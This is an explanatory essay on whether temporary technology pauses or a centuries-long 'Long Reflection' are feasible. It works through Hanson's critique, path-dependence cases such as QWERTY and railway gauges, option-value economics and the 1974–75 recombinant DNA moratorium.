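# Temporary technology pauses and irreversible change over centuries

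## The question and where it comes from

A technology pause is a decision to temporarily stop or slow work in some area of technology, usually to learn more about its dangers before continuing. Most pauses last months or years. A few philosophers who write about the very long future have proposed a far longer delay, which they call the Long Reflection. For centuries, or in some versions a million years, humanity would hold off from its largest irreversible steps while it worked out what kind of future is worth having. The economist Robin Hanson attacked the idea in a blog post of October 2021. He granted that slowing change in a few areas for limited times might be possible, but argued that preventing practically irreversible change for centuries was not, at least not in any world much like ours. The dispute is over whether he is right about which delays are possible, and whether the ones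 he allows can do anything for the long-term future.

### The Long Reflection

The idea comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He described it in two interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery even though he was brilliant and took ethics seriously. He argues that people today are probably making moral mistakes just as serious, and that a civilisation that spread to other stars would take those mistakes with it. So he would have humanity first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing, then spend a very long time working out what is of value, and only then act on the answer. He imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years,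 with far more knowledge than anyone has now, without settling the stars or building civilisation to any one plan in the meantime. AI systems might supply arguments, but he would have people judge what is right and wrong, at least at first. He thinks it would be reckless to tell a very capable AI to work out what is right and then do it.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. His strategy, quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, has three stages: reach existential security, hold the Long Reflection, then achieve our potential. *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the book, reproduces what Ord wrote about the middle stage. He hopes for a final answer to which future would be best, but he allows that reason may not be able to settle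 some disagreements. In that case, the task would be to find the future that best reconciles the remaining views.

Existential security is a condition in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Keeping it low is the demanding part, because if the risk in every year is p, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. At a risk of one in a thousand per year, humanity has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. The longer the reflection, then, the safer the world has to be before it starts. To keep the total risk under 1 per cent, a reflection of 10,000 years needs a yearly risk of about one in a million, and a reflection of a million years needs one in a hundred million. The entry on existential security on the EA Forum, the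 discussion site of the effective altruism movement, accordingly splits Ord's first stage into two steps, in which humanity would first reduce present dangers and then virtually eliminate future ones.

Given that much safety, both philosophers think waiting would sacrifice little. The universe is expanding, and every year galaxies pass beyond the reach of any ship from Earth. Ord estimates that this loses about one part in five billion of humanity's potential per year. At that rate, waiting ten thousand years would lose two parts in a million, and waiting a million years would lose one part in five thousand. An extinction risk of even one in a million per year is five thousand times larger than that yearly loss, which is why it matters so much to put security first. MacAskill compares the wait to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years,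 10,000 of them correspond to about seven hours in a life of eighty years.

Neither sum includes what people would lose by living through the wait. Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, an essay that Hanson draws on, puts their number at 500 generations. Stocker's main objection is to the order of the stages. He suggests that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but the Long Reflection is supposed to examine such decisions before anyone makes them. The same applies to altering human beings so that they reason better. If he is right, some of the largest irreversible choices come before the reflection begins, whatever anyone intends. He also doubts that there is a single best future to discover, since some worthwhile values may be incompatible. This report need not settle that second doubt, because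 Hanson's claim, if true, does not depend on what the philosophers would have found.

Proposed lengths for the reflection differ by a factor of thousands. Ord's guess in the book is "centuries (or more)". MacAskill spoke of 10,000 years, or tens of thousands, in the first of his 2018 interviews and of "a million years or something" in the second. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists these alongside two figures from 2019: perhaps tens of thousands of years, from the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and thousands or millions, from the essayist Wei Dai. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill wrote of "many centuries". In a 2026 comment on Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord said he would ideally want thousands of years. None of these figures comes with an estimate of how fast moral knowledge grows, and they are probably best read as meaning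 "much longer than anyone is used to". Hanson's objection begins to apply at centuries, so it covers even the shortest proposal.

It is even less clear what would have to stop, and this question matters more. Ord's wording is fairly narrow. He would wait before "embarking on major irreversible changes to our future", by which he means committing humanity to one vision of it. MacAskill puts it more broadly. He told his interviewer that he wanted to lock in as little as possible, where "lock-in" means fixing values or institutions so that later generations cannot change them. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson's review of the 2022 book, quotes him as seeing a reason to prevent smaller lock-ins too. MacAskill concedes a paradox here, since people would have to lock in some institutions to keep values open.

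Yet MacAskill also wants a good deal to keep changing. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), a critical essay by the forum writer Larks, quotes passages in which he favours cultural diversity, fairly free migration and possibly international rules to stop any one country becoming too populous. Settling other stars would wait. Larks thinks harsh limits on economic growth are a natural interpretation of the book, but acknowledges that it does not clearly require them. Readers therefore have some grounds for picturing a frozen world, though MacAskill never explicitly asks for one.

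### Hanson's concession and his claim

Hanson argues against that frozen world. He thinks the philosophers have misjudged how much of ordinary life is irreversible. He grants that it might be possible "to slow change in a few limited areas for limited times", which would leave a bit longer to consider especially important actions. But preventing practically irreversible change wholesale, over many centuries, seems to him "simply inconsistent with anything like our familiar world".

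Three arguments support the second half. First, many small local choices push in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be enormously difficult to reverse. Second, preventing such changes everywhere would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than guarding against a few particular catastrophes. Hanson would call this coordination world government. Third, people who had lived under such a regime for a long time would come to see a static world as proper, so if a small group could veto ending the regime, it might last forever.

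Hanson gives no argument for the first half. He does not say which areas he has in mind, how long a limited time is, or what anyone could accomplish in it. His phrase "might be possible" is weak, and leaves open whether a pause would be of much use. In his review of MacAskill's book, he writes that more deliberation probably would not hurt, but he objects to the central powers that would be needed to make room for it.

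Ord calls Hanson's reading of the proposal a "straw man" and says in his 2026 comment that neither he nor MacAskill ever proposed banning all new technology.

### Irreversible change, limited pauses and general halts

Much of this disagreement is about how broadly to define "irreversible". No amount of effort can undo some changes, such as the extinction of a species whose genes no one has kept. Hanson is talking about the much larger class of practically irreversible changes, which people could undo in principle, but only with more resources or coordination than anyone could realistically supply. One example is a city built around the car over sixty years. The residents could move their houses closer together, bring the shops back to the centre and lay tram lines down every main road, but no mayor could ever get them to do it. The category has a blurred edge because the resources and coordination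 needed vary by degree, so reasonable people could disagree about whether a given change belongs in it.

A limited pause is a halt or slowdown in one named area of technology that is intended to be temporary. For example, when an aviation authority grounds one type of aircraft until engineers have found and repaired a fault, every other type keeps flying. The airlines know the pause's end condition, meaning the date, finding or decision that will lift it.

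A general halt prevents all practically irreversible change, in every area, for a long period. Strict heritage protection does something similar on a small scale, as when a village homeowner may not replace a window with one of a different shape. A general halt would extend that kind of rule to trades, languages, family size and religious belief, and apply it to the whole planet for, say, five hundred years. Hanson understandably thinks this would leave little of the familiar world intact.

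However, a delay's breadth and length can vary separately, and Hanson's sentence covers only two combinations. He accepts narrow, short delays and rejects broad, long ones, but does not address delays that are narrow and long, such as a thousand-year ban on settling other stars. Ord's wording in *The Precipice* fits that kind of delay better than it fits a general halt. Someone would still have to enforce such a ban for a thousand years, so it does not escape Hanson's worries just by being narrow, but the enforcers could ignore nearly all everyday activity.

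### Three questions

Is a short pause a small version of the general halt, or a different kind of thing? If it is a small version, it should bring milder forms of the difficulties Hanson describes: it would need some policing, some people would lose by it, and what everyone regards as normal would shift somewhat. Making the pause longer or wider would make each difficulty worse, and the useful question would be how long or wide it could be before they became unbearable. If a pause is a different kind of thing, because it has a named target and leaves everything around it free to change, then the impossibility of a general halt would not count against pauses. But while one field is paused, the rest of the world goes on making practically irreversible changes, and some of them may determine what happens in that field once work resumes.

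Can a short pause stay short? The grounded aircraft fly again because engineers can find the fault and everyone can check the repair. Many pauses have a vaguer purpose. Dai (2026) criticizes proposals to pause AI for this vagueness: "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" His own answer is that humans are currently too flawed to build very powerful technologies safely, and that correcting the flaws will take a long process that may not succeed. People who accept that reasoning have no obvious point at which to lift the pause, while those who reject it may want to lift it at once. Without an end condition that both sides accept, a pause can collapse before it achieves its purpose, or people can keep renewing it until it becomes a long halt that nobody voted for.

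Can short pauses in technology protect anything over centuries? Five years is half of one per cent of a thousand. A pause that only delays every later event by five years leaves the thousand-year outlook much as it was, because the same dangers still arrive. To matter on that scale, the pause has to allow time for something that would otherwise have come too late, such as a safeguard, a discovery about the danger, or a different decision at a point of no return, and the effects have to last after the pause ends. Another possibility is to pause again each time a new danger comes into view and let change go on freely in between. That might cover centuries without halting change for the whole period, but it would mean imposing and lifting pauses many times, and each one would have to end when it should.

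## How ordinary development becomes practically irreversible

Hanson's case against a long halt rests on his claim that small local choices add up to practically irreversible change without anyone deciding on it. He writes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that these choices are often correlated, so they push in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

Ordinary development becomes practically irreversible mainly because people's choices are correlated. Hanson says that choices are correlated across people and across time, and also across "actions, expectations, and desires". If a thousand households each tossed a coin to decide between a house in town and a house on the edge of it, the result would almost always be within about fifty of an even split, and the city would keep its shape. Real households, however, look at what other households have done. Hanson gives no worked example, but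 the car-dependent city fits well. A family buys a car because the shops have moved to the ring road, and the shops moved because other families had bought cars. A developer builds far from the tram line because she expects a new road. Children who grow up with a garden want one when they are adults.

Economists call this kind of process path dependence, the tendency of early, sometimes accidental, choices to determine later ones. They have a simple model of it and have argued for decades about how often it happens.

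### Arthur's model of competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), provides the standard model. Two technologies, A and B, do the same job. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks one technology and keeps it. For example, half of them might initially value A at 10 and B at 8, while the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Both technologies improve with use, so each earlier adopter of a technology might add 1 to its value for the next person.

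At first everyone follows their own taste. But if five people have chosen A and two have chosen B, A is worth 8 + 5 = 13 to a newcomer who prefers B, and B is worth 10 + 2 = 12, so the newcomer chooses A. The next person has even more reason to choose A, whatever their taste. The table shows how much more A is worth than B to each type of newcomer as A's lead grows.

| A's lead in adopters | To someone who prefers A | To someone who prefers B |
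|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | +4 | 0 |
| 3 | +5 | +1 |
| 103 | +105 | +101 |

When A leads by two adopters, a person who prefers B is indifferent, and we can assume they still choose B. When A leads by three, everyone chooses A from then on. Until one technology leads by three, the lead moves up and down like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, and it takes nine adopters on average to reach that point. Each technology starts with an even chance of winning. If the first person to arrive happens to prefer A, A's chance rises to two in three, and if the second does too, it rises to five in six, although the order of arrival has nothing to do with either technology's merits.

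More generally, lock-in happens once the lead exceeds the strength of the minority's preference divided by the value each adopter adds, which here is 2 ÷ 1. *Path Dependence*, a survey of the field by the economic historian Douglas Puffert, gives a version of Arthur's figures in which value rises by one point for every ten adopters. Lock-in still happens eventually, but the lead has to exceed 20, which takes about 440 adopters on average instead of nine.

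The last row of the table is the important one for Hanson. When A has just reached a lead of three, a subsidy slightly above 1 would win the next B-lover back to B. A hundred adopters later, this would take a subsidy above 101. Arthur (1983) describes this loss of flexibility in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, which sets out an earlier version of the model. He calls an outcome "flexible" if an arbitrarily small change in the payoffs, made at any stage, can still affect what people choose later. He illustrates the loss with an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side is far enough ahead, a small reward to individual drivers for switching would achieve nothing, since no one wants to be the only driver on the other side.

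The model assumes that nobody can wait or look ahead and that no company owns either technology. It also assumes that a technology keeps gaining value as more people use it, which often doesn't happen. Arthur's own counterexample is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as it spreads because the good dam sites run out. Technologies like that tend to share a market, and small early events have no lasting effect. So the model supports Hanson's claim that correlated change is common, but it gives no reason to think that all change is correlated.

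### The dispute over the keyboard

The most famous real example is the QWERTY keyboard, named after the first six letters on its top row. The economic historian Paul David told its history in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal bars from jamming, and the Remington company began making it in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the whole United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were selling machines without the jamming problem. Late in the decade, people began to teach touch typing, and they taught it on Remington's keyboard. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had. Between 1895 and 1905, the main rival manufacturers started to offer QWERTY too.

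David attributes the result to three conditions: the machine and the typist's skill had to match, a layout became cheaper to use as more people used it, and typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, while typists had to retrain, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. David also believed the industry had settled on the "wrong system". The rival Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, was supposed to be so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days in US Navy experiments in the 1940s.

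The claim that the market settled on an inferior keyboard has held up badly. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to Puffert, they showed that the claims of a dramatic advantage came from dubious experiments, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Puffert also reports that the ergonomics expert Donald Norman thinks QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. Laboratory evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes experiments from 2009 in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product, and found none.

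It is not even clear that QWERTY was an accident. The economist Neil Kay (2011) defended David and Arthur with probability calculations in *Separating Myth from Probability*. But Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to jamming. In early machines, letters whose bars sat next to each other tended to jam, so the aim was to keep common letter pairs apart. Typing Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words, would have used adjacent bars in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak.

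The two sides disagree about whether the world chose badly, but neither thinks it could easily switch, so it hardly matters for Hanson's purposes who wins the argument. The critics' main defence of QWERTY is that retraining everyone would cost more than it would gain, a claim that Puffert thinks still stands. This is close to Hanson's definition of a practically irreversible change. The hardware is no obstacle. By 1985 the Apple IIc had a built-in switch that instantly changed its keyboard to Dvorak, but David doubted at the time that many people would use it.

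### Railways and coal wagons

The width of railway track, which has shaped transport across whole continents, shows how long an early choice can last. The engineer George Stephenson learned his trade on a coal tramway near Newcastle whose rails were 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He used the same width, or gauge, for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many other early lines. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert reports that more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's gauge, although engineers have usually favoured something wider.

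None of the original track or rolling stock is still in use, but the gauge remains because railways replace equipment piece by piece, and each new wheel has to fit the old rail. New lines copied their neighbours' gauge for the same reason. By the 1870s North America had six gauges in wide use, which raised costs and worsened service where regions with different gauges met. North American railways agreed on a common standard fairly quickly once long-distance traffic grew, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Spain still uses a different gauge from France because converting would cost an estimated five billion dollars.

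Britain's coal wagons are a better example of a known bad outcome that persisted. The economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them for being too small in 1915. Puffert cites a later study by the historian Peter Scott, who estimated that larger, modern wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent and returned about 24 per cent a year to society. Another historian, Van Vleck, thought the small wagons made more sense than this estimate suggests. Replacing them was difficult because the collieries owned many of them, the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalised the coal mines and railways after the Second World War.

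The wagons were practically irreversible for decades, until a change of ownership made them reversible. Practical irreversibility therefore depends on the institutions of the time as well as on the physical facts. This qualifies Hanson's argument, but it may not comfort his opponents, since the remedy in this case was for the state to take over two whole industries.

### When people's wishes change

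In Arthur's model, tastes never change. People who prefer B still prefer it after A has won, and would vote for a simultaneous switch if someone organised one. Hanson includes desires among the things that change together, which makes reversal harder in another way, because people may no longer want it.

Family size is a good example. In most countries women now have far fewer children than their great-grandmothers did. Reliable contraception made this easier, but each couple also responds to what other couples do. When small families are normal, employers expect women to have careers, landlords build small flats, and parents spend more on each child. Young people grow up around families of one or two children and want the same. A government that wanted families of six again could pay a bonus for each birth, but this would act on one couple at a time, like the reward to Arthur's individual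 drivers. Very few couples still want six children, and there is no large group who would have them if everyone else did.

Some economists think conventions and institutions are path dependent, much as technologies are. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) points out that shared historical experience gives people matching expectations, which let them coordinate without anyone in charge. If everyone expects a rule to hold, each person benefits from following it. However, there is less evidence about conventions and institutions than about products. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes have no empirical support in private markets, but acknowledge that less is known outside them. Unfortunately, the Long Reflection is about values and institutions, which lie mostly outside markets.

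### How quickly change accumulates

Economic growth gives a rough idea of the scale. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year doubles in 35 years. After 100 years it is about 7 times its original size (1.02¹⁰⁰ ≈ 7.2), and after 300 years about 380 times. Even at 1 per cent a year, it is about 2.7 times its original size after one century and about 20 times after three.

Suppose the stock of buildings, machines and roads grows at the same 2 per cent a year, and none of it wears out. What existed at the start would make up 14 per cent of the total after a century and about a quarter of 1 per cent after three. Nearly all of the rest would have been built to fit something that came after the starting date. Returning to an earlier arrangement would mean rebuilding most of the stock or leaving it unused.

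But size is an imperfect measure of irreversibility, and economic growth also weakens Hanson's argument, because a richer society can afford more repairs. If converting Spain's railways always cost five billion dollars in today's money, after a century of 2 per cent growth the cost would be only a seventh as large relative to the economy. The cost may not stay fixed, however. In Arthur's model it rises with every new adopter, and real railway networks became harder to convert as they spread. Whether a change becomes practically irreversible therefore depends on which grows faster, a society's wealth or the number of things that depend on the change. Hanson assumes that the number of dependent things usually grows faster. That seems plausible for city layouts and languages, but he offers no measurements, and in the case of the North American railways wealth grew faster.

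### Irreversible in principle and irreversible in practice

A commenter on Hanson's argument suggested that a Long Reflection could permit many changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. It would only need to forbid those that no one could reverse even in principle, and to preserve some core of truth-seeking to guide humanity's long-term direction. On this view, cities, keyboards and family sizes could change freely, and most of Hanson's objection would no longer apply.

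Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how many resources and how much coordination one allows. With no limit on either, he said, it is unclear that any choice short of total extinction is irreversible. This is a slight overstatement, since no one can unburn coal, bring back the dead, or reach galaxies that have passed out of range. But these exceptions do little to support the commenter's position, because a rule against everything physically irreversible would forbid ordinary acts such as lighting a fire.

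The standard also seems to permit too much. A worldwide dictatorship that controlled every school and every weapon would be reversible in principle, since its subjects could all decide to stop obeying at once. So would a religion that everyone had come to believe. MacAskill and Ord most want to avoid these kinds of lock-in, which are frightening because reversing them would take more coordination than anyone could supply. Defenders of the Long Reflection therefore can't rely on reversibility in principle without giving up much of what they wanted to protect. They have to care about practical irreversibility, and they need some way to distinguish cases like the dictatorship from cases like the keyboard.

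### Where a threshold could lie

In a passage of *The Precipice* that Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, Ord asks for confidence before any bold action that could "plausibly lock in substantial aspects" of humanity's future. This test works reasonably well when an identifiable person or government takes an identifiable step, such as launching the first ship to settle another star. It works much less well for the process Hanson describes, in which no single action is bold. Stephenson, for example, was building one railway between two English cities. Even one of Ord's own examples, giving people the freedom to adopt new biological forms, is a permission followed by millions of separate choices, and those choices, rather than the permission, would be hard to undo.

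Arthur's idea of flexibility suggests a stricter line, at the point where small incentives stop working. This line has the advantage of sometimes being measurable. But in the worked example that point comes after a lead of three, so the line would include nearly every technical standard and most social customs. A body that tried to stop all of them would impose the general halt that Hanson says is impossible.

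A third option is to compare the cost of reversal with the benefit, as economists do when deciding whether to replace a bad standard. If switching costs more than it gains, a society should keep what it has. This is sensible for railway gauges but circular for values, because people would have to weigh the costs and benefits using their current values, and the purpose of the Long Reflection is to find out whether those are right.

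The commenter's second condition, about keeping a core of truth-seeking, may be more useful than the first because it concerns how a change affects later choices rather than how expensive the change is. Spain's rail gauge is expensive to replace, but Spaniards can still discuss replacing it, work out the price, and pay it if they decide to. A dictatorship that controls the schools prevents that kind of discussion. This threshold would count a change as grave if it left later generations unable to recognise a mistake or unable to act on it. Most of what Hanson lists as ordinary irreversible change would not count as grave.

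It would still leave hard cases. Family size passes the test if only what people may discuss matters, but a population that shrank for several centuries would have fewer people to take part in the discussion. Slow changes in what people want might also make some options unthinkable to everyone, even if every institution of free debate survived. Hanson could fairly say that ordinary cultural change does this all the time.

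### Whether irreversible change is a loss

A change can be irreversible and do no harm. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice fixes later ones, but the result is as good as any other, as when a man always parts his hair on the left because he happened to start that way. In the second, the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. In the third, people knew or could have known of a better feasible option and still ended up with the worse one. Liebowitz and Margolis think the first two are common and the third very rare, at least in markets, because someone who sees that a better technology is losing has a reason to buy it, sell it cheaply to early users, and profit later.

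Their distinction applies well to customs and values, although their argument about profit does not, since nobody owns a language or a moral belief and could sell it at a discount. More time for thought would achieve nothing in the first case, but it could help in the second if the missing knowledge arrived during the wait. Puffert describes a possible example from nuclear power, where the researcher Robin Cowan argued that Cold War governments rushed a submarine reactor design into civilian use before anyone had properly developed the alternatives, some of which might have been better.

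The railways are less encouraging. Lock-in was often useful, because the greatest losses came from having several gauges, and a region that settled early on the same gauge as its neighbours avoided them. A delay probably would not have produced a better choice either. In the late 1830s, locomotive builders were finding Stephenson's gauge too narrow for the engines they wanted to make, and a committee of experts would probably have picked something wider. Better locomotive designs soon removed much of the advantage of a wider gauge. By the 1860s many promoters wanted narrower track, which could follow the curves of mountain valleys and save on bridges and tunnels. Today many engineers would again choose a wider gauge, so thirty years of careful study starting in 1835 might have ended with a recommendation they would consider worse than the gauge Stephenson took from a coal tramway.

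## What a temporary pause buys

The railway gauges suggest that people can study a choice for decades and still get it wrong. A pause is worthwhile only if what people learn or prepare during it outweighs what they give up by waiting. Economists have stated this trade-off precisely, and we can test it against two pauses in biology. In the 1970s biologists stopped some of their own work on splicing genes from different species, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding some research that made dangerous viruses more dangerous.

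### Option value

Nobody in Arthur's model of competing technologies can wait, but other economists worked out in 1974 what waiting would be worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a wilderness that someone wants to develop, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. The government can still build the road ten years later, but once it does, it cannot get the old forest back. If it might learn in those ten years how much people value the forest, then waiting has a value beyond the pleasure of walking there. This is option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value" because economists already used "option value" for a related idea about people who dislike risk.

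The cost-benefit analysis guidance from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists three conditions that must all be present: uncertainty, an irreversible step, and an opportunity to learn more before taking it.

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 4 as soon as people start to use it. Later it turns out to be worth either 20 more or 20 less, with an equal chance of each, and nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Acting now is worth 4 + ½(20) − ½(20) = 4 on average. Waiting means giving up the initial 4. If people are sure to learn during the wait which outcome it will be, they will go ahead only when the news is good, so waiting is worth ½(20) + ½(0) = 10 on average. If they can't learn this during the wait, they face the same odds afterward, which are worth zero on average, so they have lost the 4 and gained nothing.

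Most real pauses fall somewhere in between. If q is the chance that the answer arrives in time, waiting is worth 10q, which is more than 4 only if q is above 40 per cent. Even an imperfect test can be enough. If it gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, waiting is worth ½(14) − ½(6) = 4, just enough to break even. But a pause during which nobody does the research is a pure loss in this example.

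Henry proved a general version of this. A planner who replaces an uncertain quantity with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if she is indifferent to risk. The average of +20 and −20 is 0, so she would compare 4 for acting with 0 for waiting, and act. She would miss the 10 because she ignored her ability to change her mind.

Supporters of a pause can also overstate what it gains. A certain answer is worth 10 to people who would wait anyway, but only 6 to people who would have gone ahead, because they give up the 4 that going ahead was worth. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value differs from the value of information in the whole decision, although one bounds the other.

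The result depends heavily on what people believe at the start. If they think the technology has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well, acting now is worth 4 + 16 − 4 = 16, and waiting for a certain answer is also worth 16. Anyone more confident than that should oppose the pause even if it is sure to settle the question. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −20, acting now at even odds is worth −36, and the best choice is never to act if no answer is expected. A pause then does some good by avoiding a terrible bet, but it amounts to a ban because it never gives anyone a reason to resume.

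The example treats development as all or nothing, but most technologies can be developed to different degrees. Hanemann found that some of his conclusions need changing when people can choose how much to develop. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are too unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since a research team that breaks up during a pause may never come together again.

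### Safeguards, consent and costs

People can use a pause to make a technology less dangerous, even if they never find out how dangerous it was. Suppose engineers use the pause to develop a safeguard that cuts the loss in the bad case from 20 to 4. Going ahead after the pause is then worth ½(20) − ½(4) = 8, twice as much as acting at once. Any safeguard that brings the loss below 12 would justify the wait. Defences outside the laboratory can also reduce the loss. A stock of vaccine, for example, limits the harm from an escaped virus even if nobody learns how likely an escape is.

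A pause can also make rules easier to introduce. In Arthur's model, each earlier adopter makes it harder to change a newcomer's mind, and safety rules may follow a similar pattern. Laboratories that have not yet bought equipment or trained staff can adopt a common standard at little cost, but a regulator who arrives ten years later has to persuade all of them to rebuild. The delay also gives governments time to set up a body to enforce the standard, and it gives the people who would bear the risk a chance to say whether they accept it. Giving them that chance matters in its own right and may prevent a backlash later.

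However, people lose the technology's benefits while they wait. If it would have led to a new drug, some patients will die of the disease during the pause. Work can also move to another country, funder or method. A country that pauses while a rival carries on gives up its own gain of 4 and may still suffer the loss of 20 if the rival's work goes wrong.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join genes from bacteria to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Laboratories commonly copied DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might carry tumour genes into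 people. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*.

Berg's decision to give up his tumour-virus experiment did not bind anyone else. In 1972 a laboratory in San Francisco isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves sticky ends, and by the following summer biologists could see how to splice genes from almost any source. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, some of the scientists who were writing to request materials planned the same type of experiment. Biologists at a conference in 1973 asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg.

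In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA that bacteria pass to one another. The eleven signatories did not ask for a pause in any other biological research, though they asked scientists to think carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

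The signatories wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better, "or until adequate methods are developed for preventing their spread". In the worked example, waiting can beat acting in the same two ways, by providing an answer or a safeguard. The signatories also called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave everyone a date for deciding what to do.

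Scientists complied, though not all gladly. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls widespread consternation but says the moratorium was "universally observed". Roy Curtiss, at the University of Alabama, gave up experiments he had already started and wrote a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter restrictions in some areas. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut bacteria, complained that the signatories had been pompous.

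About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the experiments they had stopped. They had learned very little about the hazards. Berg acknowledges that they had few data, and Fredrickson explains that this was partly because the answers would ultimately have to come from those same experiments. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now called for an end to the moratorium. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months.

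The main change was the prospect of a safeguard. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, led a session on breeding bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside a laboratory. That night, some of the virus specialists designed a safer virus on paper. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) thought that such organisms could improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They proposed four levels of containment to match four levels of estimated risk. At the lowest, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would pass through airlocks, shower on the way out, and filter or burn the exhaust air. Some experiments stayed off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous organisms and those with toxin genes.

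On the last morning, 27 February, Brenner put a sentence to the vote: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." The scientists agreed overwhelmingly. Four or five opposed the full statement, including Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the original letter. The moratorium had lasted just over seven months. The next day a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for government-supported laboratories.

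Detailed guidelines followed in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. Time reports that they continued the ban on the potentially most dangerous experiments. They also set a numerical standard for Brenner's idea. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the middle of three biological safety levels required strains of *E. coli* so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

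So the scientists did limited experiments behind barriers and learned from those, rather than waiting for an answer or going ahead as if there were no danger. The worked example leaves out this choice. Suppose guarded experiments yield 2 at once instead of 4, lose 1 if the technology is dangerous, and settle the question. They are worth 2 − ½(1) + 10 = 11.5, which is better than a pause that is certain to produce the answer. This works only if the barriers keep the possible loss small, which nobody at Asilomar could prove.

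Most of the learning about recombinant DNA came after the pause. In 1977 a conference at Falmouth concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes how the NIH eased its rules for experiments with *E. coli* in January 1979, after none of those experiments had done any harm. A year later, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the NIH again lowered the containment requirements for some work with the standard strain, which about 80 per cent of all studies used.

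The danger seems not to have existed. Berg writes that scientists have done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented hazard to public health. This does not show that the moratorium was a mistake, because waiting always looks foolish afterwards when the technology turns out well. In the worked example, when it does, people who acted at once get 24 and people who waited get 20. Fredrickson similarly thinks that a fair judgement of Asilomar has to ignore both the absence of hazards and the discoveries that followed.

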